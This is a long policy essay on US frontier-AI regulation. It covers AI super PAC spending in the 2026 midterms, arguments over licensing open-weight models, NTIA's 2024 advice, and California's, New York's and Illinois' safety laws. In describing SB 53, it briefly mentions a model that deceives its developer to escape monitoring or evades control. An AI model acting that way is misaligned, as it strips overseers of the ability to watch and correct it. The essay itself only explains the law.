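The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's RAISE Act, which makes frontier developers publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and he still lost. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals for the whole campaign:

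| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because of the races it chose. It backed many candidates in safe seats, and Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. It often lost the riskier races it entered in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees tied to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

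Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came to support the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law. Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The results may owe more to a national swing toward the Democrats and to anger about data centers, which many towns blame for higher electricity bills and noise. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Voters can believe that without having an opinion on whether developers should need permission to release a model, and the candidates rarely campaigned on that question.

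Anthropic was asking for more than transparency by then. When it announced its July gift, it said governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power would need a federal law to apply nationwide. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Wiener and Rutinel will both sit in the House, so neither can provide one of those votes.

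## Open-weight models and the 2024 decision not to restrict them

One objection to licensing concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Much of the backlash against AI safety groups was about their motives and funding, but this objection would apply even if no supporter of licensing stood to gain from it.

According to the argument against licensing open-weight models, a license is useful because it binds someone who controls the model. If the model turns out to be dangerous, an agency can order its developer to fix it, cut off a user or shut it down. Nobody can do that once copies of the weights are on thousands of computers. The developer of an open-weight model therefore could not meet the conditions of a license, and requiring one for every capable model would in effect forbid publishing the weights of such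 models. That would leave the best AI to a few large companies and make it harder for outsiders to study.

### Commercial and scholarly critics

Companies with a stake in open models made the argument most loudly. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that there should be "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever." The same month, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, told a House committee that open-source AI lets small companies share in the economic gains. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned on X that "a small number of companies will control AI" if campaigns about AI's dangers succeeded.

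Meta, Marc Andreessen and Hugging Face all had money at stake. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models cost it little revenue and put pressure on the prices of companies like OpenAI. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in Mistral, a French developer of open models. Hugging Face would have far less to host if developers stopped publishing models. These interests are about as strong as OpenAI's interest in a license, and they are equally weak evidence about whether the argument is right.

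Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is harder to classify. The day after President Biden signed his AI order, it released the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement conceded that people can abuse open models but called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst." LeCun signed it, as did many academics with no product to defend.

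Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest scholarly version of this argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology in June 2023. They first argued that licensing would be hard to enforce. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, and falling costs would force it to monitor ever smaller ones. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

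Narayanan and Kapoor also estimated the cost of training Falcon, then one of the best open language models. Its developers used 384 graphics processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At Amazon's rates of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected bulk discounts to bring it below $1 million. They concluded that a license limited to the most powerful models would "at most, buy a few years of time."

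"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications depend on one company's model, a single security flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rejects once may be rejected by every employer that uses it. This prediction partly conflicts with the claim about enforcement, since a rule that anyone can evade does little to protect incumbents. Both can be true if startups and universities obey the law while criminals and foreign developers ignore it. But in that case the license would still keep dangerous models away from most Americans for as long as it worked.

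### Licensing a model before publication

The factual claim about control is mostly right. *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards with modest further training and then share the altered version. The developer can't see what they do or cut off their access. Removing the weights from Hugging Face would not help much, because users can share their own copies. Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

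The government has some leverage over very large models because they usually run in commercial data centers, as NTIA observed. An order to cloud companies could therefore reach most ordinary users, though not a group with its own hardware. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

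A licensing system could still allow publication. Heron's developer controls the model until it uploads the weights, so an agency could require permission for the upload. The agency's testers could remove Heron's safeguards, as some users certainly would, and see what the model could then do. If it gave no serious help with weapons, the agency could approve publication without expecting anyone to monitor or recall it. The 2024 proposal by Romney and three other senators included a license of this kind for low-risk models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a later paper from the free-market Manhattan Institute, makes a related proposal to protect AI companies from antitrust law if they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

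Other conditions would amount to a ban. For instance, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework expected license holders to report harmful incidents, which a developer that can't see its users would struggle to do. The objection is therefore strong against licenses that impose continuing duties, but much weaker against those that require only a single decision before release.

A high threshold would also have exempted nearly every developer. Meta's largest open model in July 2024, Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, by the company's account, which is 38 percent of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order and Romney's proposal. No university or startup was close. But a fixed threshold becomes less accurate with time. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* pointed out that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat a Llama 2 model with 70 billion on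 several benchmarks, although only the larger one met the size test in Biden's order. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, and would then begin to cover the small developers it had promised to exempt.

The best argument for restricting some models anyway is that publication is irreversible. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the risks of publishing some future models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should then hold back the weights, at least at first. The government can reverse a mistaken ban on Heron's publication a year later, but if it mistakenly allows publication, it can't get the weights back. Delay also does some permanent harm, such as lost research and engineers moving abroad, but that is easier to bear than an epidemic.

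Seger and her coauthors also questioned whether outsiders need the weights. A developer could instead give vetted researchers deeper access or release a model in stages. This would preserve some research, but the company would choose the researchers and could exclude its critics. It would also do little about concentration, though publishing the weights does less about that than its defenders sometimes imply, because a startup that downloads Llama can build products with it but still cannot afford to train the next one.

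Some critics also object on First Amendment grounds, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines licensing specifically, concludes that the amendment does not rule out regulation.

### The Commerce Department's inquiry

Section 4.6 of Biden's order required the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and report its recommendations. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. In one, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating publication (Mozilla 2024).

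NTIA organized its analysis around marginal risk, the harm that publishing a model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. The idea came largely from academics. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) had proposed a six-step method for measuring it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps as specifying the threat, examining the risk that exists without open models, examining the defenses that exist without them, presenting evidence of the added risk, considering how hard it would be to defend against, and stating the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and his coauthors applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

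NTIA's version has three conditions. The risk must be greater if the weights are public than if they are not. It must exceed the risk from smaller models and from ordinary technology such as search engines. It must also exceed the risk from weights that other developers have already published, because no rule can recall them.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 amateurs try to make a dangerous virus. Ten would succeed with search engines and existing open models, 12 with a closed version of Heron that refuses most dangerous requests, and 15 with a published Heron whose safeguards they had removed. The marginal risk of publishing Heron instead of selling access to it is the three additional successes, which NTIA would weigh against the marginal benefits.

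Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA to consider marginal risk. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing subsidiary, said the evidence did not support government restrictions. The agreement is understandable, since it would be strange to ban a model for giving out information anyone can find in a library. But the marginal-risk test has a weakness when many developers release models in turn. If ten successive models each add three successes to the one before, every release looks tolerable even though the total rises by 30. NTIA partly anticipated this and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

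*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related criticism that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm a model will eventually cause, because users may later find ways around its safeguards or train them away. The paper also finds that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor and his coauthors complained about the same gap.

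### NTIA's advice, and what would change it

On July 30, 2024, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights "at this time." It had considered prohibiting publication, requiring government approval before release, and actively promoting open models. It chose instead to monitor the risks and keep the option of imposing restrictions later. It said the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

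NTIA had too little information to decide whether open-weight models should be restricted. American law already allowed developers to publish their models, so they remained free to do so. Under drug law, by contrast, regulators refuse to approve a drug when they have too little information about it. Supporters of licensing could reasonably complain that the outcome depended on where the law placed the burden of proof.

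NTIA described the evidence that would justify a change in policy. It recommended that the government pick specific risks, choose indicators for each, and set thresholds in advance. Officials would consider acting if an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible responses included "pre-release model licensing" for certain classes of models.

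In an appendix, NTIA uses a grid to show how the government might respond to a model that helps a person build a weapon. The indicators are how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If a model enabled an average adult to build the weapon, even from heavily regulated materials, the only response in the grid is to restrict models. If the builder needed a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If a model enabled someone with a master's degree to build the weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either such models or the materials. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration of how to decide, not as a set of real thresholds.

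NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the monitoring capacity the plan depended on. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the models. It therefore wanted the government to test the best closed models as an early warning and to measure the "policymaking runway," the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one.

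NTIA's advice probably hurt licensing more by removing a possible sponsor than by persuading Congress. The Biden administration was the most likely to request new powers over open models, and its own agency had now told it to wait. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which did not require licenses, just one day after the advice, so its members had settled on the milder approach without NTIA's help.

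### How long a license could hold back a capability

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had previously measured a three-month lag, in October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

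The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares scores on public benchmarks with those on private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. The analysis also warns that tests can overstate the lag, because companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly. The newsletter Interconnects adds that simple, standardized tests leave out the specialized coding tools that developers train their models to use.

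Open models lag further behind closed models in hacking, which worried officials most in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of October 2026, the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

Suppose Heron, a closed model, goes on sale on June 1. On Epoch's averages, somebody would publish an open model of similar general ability around the start of October, and one with similar hacking ability in December or around New Year. If the government took the 90 days allowed in Romney's 2024 bill to review Heron, it would finish about a month before the general capability was freely available. An American license could stop an American company from publishing Heron's weights, but it would delay free access to the capability only until a foreign developer caught up.

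This is a much shorter delay than the few years Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for in 2023, and it makes licensing look hard to justify. But a delay of several months can be valuable in computer security, where defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. Anthropic followed that reasoning in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model to selected organizations first. The lag might also grow if licensing kept a model off the market altogether, because other companies could not copy its abilities through distillation without access to it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling American models.

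The short lag creates a dilemma for drafters of a licensing law. If the law covers open models, it draws opposition from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and many academics. If it exempts them, the developers of closed models bear the whole burden of a rule that holds a capability back for less than a year.

### The 2026 exemption for open models

The Trump administration faced a mild form of this dilemma when it designed its voluntary review, and it chose to exempt open-weight models. White House officials met AI companies on August 4, 2026, to discuss the plan. Three people familiar with the plan told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption included Chinese models. According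 to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on American media, the government might still review an open model later if its abilities jumped. The White House had not published the plan by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, noted that the plan's coverage was still unclear.

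A reasonable argument for the exemption is that open models trail closed ones, so the government can test closed models to learn what open models will soon be able to do, as NTIA had recommended. A Chinese developer would also be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, suggests a more political reason, that the administration wanted to keep American developers competitive with China. It also quotes Martijn Rasser, who had criticized the government's handling of Anthropic in June, as saying that a voluntary plan for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

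Dario Amodei wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. That would have suited his company, Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with cheaper open ones, but the release of an open model can't be reversed, which supports his position. When Commerce objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could turn it off for every user. The developer of an open model with the same flaw could do nothing about the copies already in circulation, so a check before release would be worth more for that model than for Fable.

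In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting the models themselves (carried by The Straits Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

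## California's vetoed safety bill and the state transparency laws that followed

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047. It passed both houses of the legislature within seven months, while no bill to license or block frontier models had reached a vote in either chamber of Congress. Because many AI companies have their headquarters or customers in California, the bill might have set rules for most of the industry without federal action.

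### The certificate in the early version

The March 2024 version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination," according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department.

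A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, build in a "kill switch," write a safety protocol and test the model after training. It could not start training or release the finished model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

Opponents who called the bill licensing could point to the new state office, the certificate that developers would have had to file with it before training, and the ban on releasing unsafe models. But developers would have made the safety determination themselves. The office would have reviewed annual certificates, written guidance and advised the attorney general about violations, but it could not have approved or refused a model. A developer could have started selling a model without hearing from the office, and could have filed the certificate based on its final tests up to 30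 days after the launch.

The ban on unreasonable risk worked more like a blocking power for the courts. If a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could ask a judge to stop the developer, or even to order it to delete the model, but the state would have to prove its case.

Critics had a better argument about the certificate's timing. A developer can't test a model that does not exist yet, so executives who signed the certificate would have been swearing to a prediction. A cautious company would probably have declined to make the determination and accepted the extra duties.

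### The version that passed

Wiener made the largest concessions in August 2024, as the bill went through its last committee in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of prosecution for perjury. He also limited the state's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, and replaced a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care," a more familiar standard from negligence law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions on August 19 and August 22.

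The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covers models made by further training a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

SB 1047's main threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million implied a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing had become cheaper than that, a developer could have trained a model with 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could have adjusted the dollar amount only for inflation. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that falling costs would force a licensing agency to monitor ever smaller training runs. SB 1047 avoided that problem, but it would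 have stopped covering models of a given size once they cost less than $100 million to train.

Before training, a developer would have to secure the model against theft and misuse, and write and publish a safety and security protocol. The developer could redact trade secrets from the published version, but the attorney general could demand the full text. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm," meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. It would have to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.

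The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy of the model under its control. Because this covered only copies under the developer's control, a company like Meta would not have had to recall copies of its open-weight models that other people had downloaded. It would still have had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause a critical harm, which a company that publishes its weights would find hard to promise.

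Other provisions followed ideas from 2023. Independent auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Microsoft had proposed in its blueprint. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

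The bill instead created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to take the division's place. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* dates this change to just before a committee vote. The board would approve the state's safety guidance and its regulations on thresholds and audits, but would not rule on individual models. One seat was for a member of the AI industry, although nobody on the board could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

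A senior executive would still sign a statement of compliance, but the first statement could be filed as late as 30 days after release and needed no one's approval. The final bill was therefore even further from a license than the original version. Its strongest provision was the safety duty, because the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against a developer that violated it. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

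### Supporters and opponents

SB 1047 came close to testing whether OpenAI's support for licensing was sincere, which the federal framework of 2023 was too vague to do. The bill was detailed and would have covered the models OpenAI was about to build. OpenAI opposed it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the national security risks of frontier models. A company can consistently ask for a national license and oppose a state safety law, since it can reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty. But Congress was not close to passing national rules, so in practice OpenAI was asking to remain unregulated for some time.

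Anthropic first said it would support the bill only with amendments. In July it asked Wiener to drop the new state division and to rely on penalties after a disaster instead of enforcement beforehand. Wiener accepted some of these changes. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain. Anthropic therefore helped make the bill less like a license, two years before Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models.

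Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Meta argued that it would discourage developers from publishing open models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, wrote on X that California should probably pass it. According to Engadget, the bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had cosponsored it.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They thought that methods for testing dangerous models were too immature to write into law and that the federal government should deal with risks to national security. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Its main political opponents were thus members of Wiener's own party, several of them from districts where the technology industry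 is a large employer. Their objection about testing was serious, since supporters of licensing had acknowledged the same gap. Congress's inaction weakened their argument for leaving national security risks to the federal government.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins with the industry's importance to the state, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security."

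This argument is a better reason to extend the bill to some smaller models than to have no law for the large ones. A year later, Newsom signed a law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. He may have changed his mind about thresholds, or minded them less when the duties were lighter. Either way, the threshold was probably not the deciding reason for the veto.

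He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system would operate in a high-risk setting, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023. Senator Hirono's objection to that argument applies here too, because Heron's developer could not separate the dangerous uses from the harmless ones before release.

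Newsom's remaining objection was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He mentioned the work of the US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. NTIA had given similar advice about open models two months earlier, and the veto, like that advice, left developers free to release their models while evidence was gathered. Yet SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence through its test records, audits and incident reports.

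In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the claim that a state has no role in national security risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models in his summary but did not criticize it, and he did not object to audits, the shutdown duty or liability.

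The industry's objections were broader. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation." Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described staunch resistance from Silicon Valley. Lobbying may have influenced Newsom more than his veto message suggests, but the message is also consistent with his wanting a frontier AI law that the industry could accept.

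### From reasonable care to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and to be able to shut their models down. The experts were more concerned with how little outsiders knew about developers' work. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended public reporting, third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

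This approach met Newsom's demand for evidence, because a disclosure law can collect evidence before anyone agrees on a safety standard. It was also much easier for companies to accept. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so a law requiring them would add little to their work.

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report. The mid-2025 version would have required developers to get annual outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis *SB 53*. The legislature later removed the audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal among many changes made to satisfy opponents. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, the revenue threshold for the main duties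 rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the attorney general lost the power to adjust who was covered. The experts had recommended more outside checking than California adopted, so their report does not fully explain why the law relies on disclosure alone.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and CalChamber and other associations wanted further amendments. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on September 13. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

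SB 1047 would have made care a duty that the state could enforce in court, whereas SB 53 mentions it only in the introductory findings, which shows how far the debate had moved. In those findings, the legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

### SB 53 in detail

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to any "frontier developer," meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later training of the same model counts toward the total. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

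A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The law requires each company to decide where to set its own danger thresholds.

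Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model, on topics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, so the state may not see it before the public does.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. For example, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only once it results in death or injury. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident even if no one is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must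 also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Employees who assess or manage safety risks may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Companies may not punish them for it, and large companies must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Contractors lost this protection during the negotiations, even though AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models. These protections may be among the law's most useful parts, since regulators are unlikely to discover on their own that a company has ignored its own test results.

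Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report faces no fine under that section.

### New York and Illinois

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, expected other states to copy the bill or write something similar, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. New York's legislature did so in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It was mostly a transparency bill, but it would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's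 *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

Later amendments removed that ban. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating the amendments, which she signed the following March. They replaced the entire text, and the new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's sentence about due care almost word for word. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

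New York added a rule that looks like a license. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. Illinois adopted nearly the same rule in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the statement to identify the company, its addresses and, if it is privately held, its main owners. Filing this information does not show that a company's models are safe. Both states let the agency prescribe the form and require more information, but turning the filing into a safety review would probably exceed what the legislatures intended.

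Illinois also requires the audits that California dropped. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, called this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described it as a move from transparency to verification.

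| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
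| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most of the figures for the three enacted laws come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audits. It doubts that many auditors will qualify, because financial auditors rarely know much about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

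### A dangerous model under three kinds of law

Suppose Heron's developer is a large company that plans to release Heron on June 1, 2028. In April its testers find that Heron gives a trained biologist substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The company has said in its published framework that it will not release a model with that capability until it has effective safeguards. The safeguards are not ready, but a competitor has just launched a similar product.

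If the company releases Heron anyway, it breaks SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million. It could avoid the fine by weakening the framework on May 20 and publishing the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Heron would then go on sale on June 1 under a framework that the public might not see until June 19. The company would still have to summarize its risk assessment honestly in the release report, which could embarrass it and alert customers. One of the testers could also warn the attorney general in April, with legal protection. But SB 53 does not provide for an order to stop the release.

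In Illinois, the company would follow much the same steps, and an auditor would check them later. If the annual audit takes place in January, the auditor would examine the decision about seven months after Heron went on sale. The company would then have another 30 days to publish the report. The auditor would report whether the company had complied with the act, which it might well have done if it changed its framework by the proper procedure. The audit would be more useful against a company that skipped its tests or hid the April result, since the auditor can see material the company keeps from the public. The prospect of an audit might also make the managers more careful in April. The state might not learn everything the auditor knows, because the company may redact the report before giving it to the agency and the attorney general.

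Under a licensing requirement, the company would have to submit the April results and wait for a decision. The agency could refuse permission until the safeguards worked, or let the company sell Heron only to vetted laboratories. Of the three arrangements, only this one could keep Heron off the market on June 1 against the company's wishes. This would work only if the agency had a standard for biological risk and people able to judge the evidence. If the testers had missed the danger and the agency had repeated their inadequate tests, it would have licensed Heron. A license for release also wouldn't stop a thief from stealing the model in April.

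SB 1047 would have fallen in between. The release would have been unlawful whatever the company's own protocol said, and the attorney general could have asked a judge to block it. But the state would have needed a tip to act in time, because the company's statement was not due until the end of June.

### Whether the state laws replaced licensing or prepared for it

The federal licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 had already failed in Congress when Newsom signed SB 53, and no state had a serious licensing bill, so transparency laws did not displace licensing by giving politicians and companies an alternative to support. In California and New York, disclosure replaced a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The ban was weaker than a license but would have given a court grounds to stop a release.

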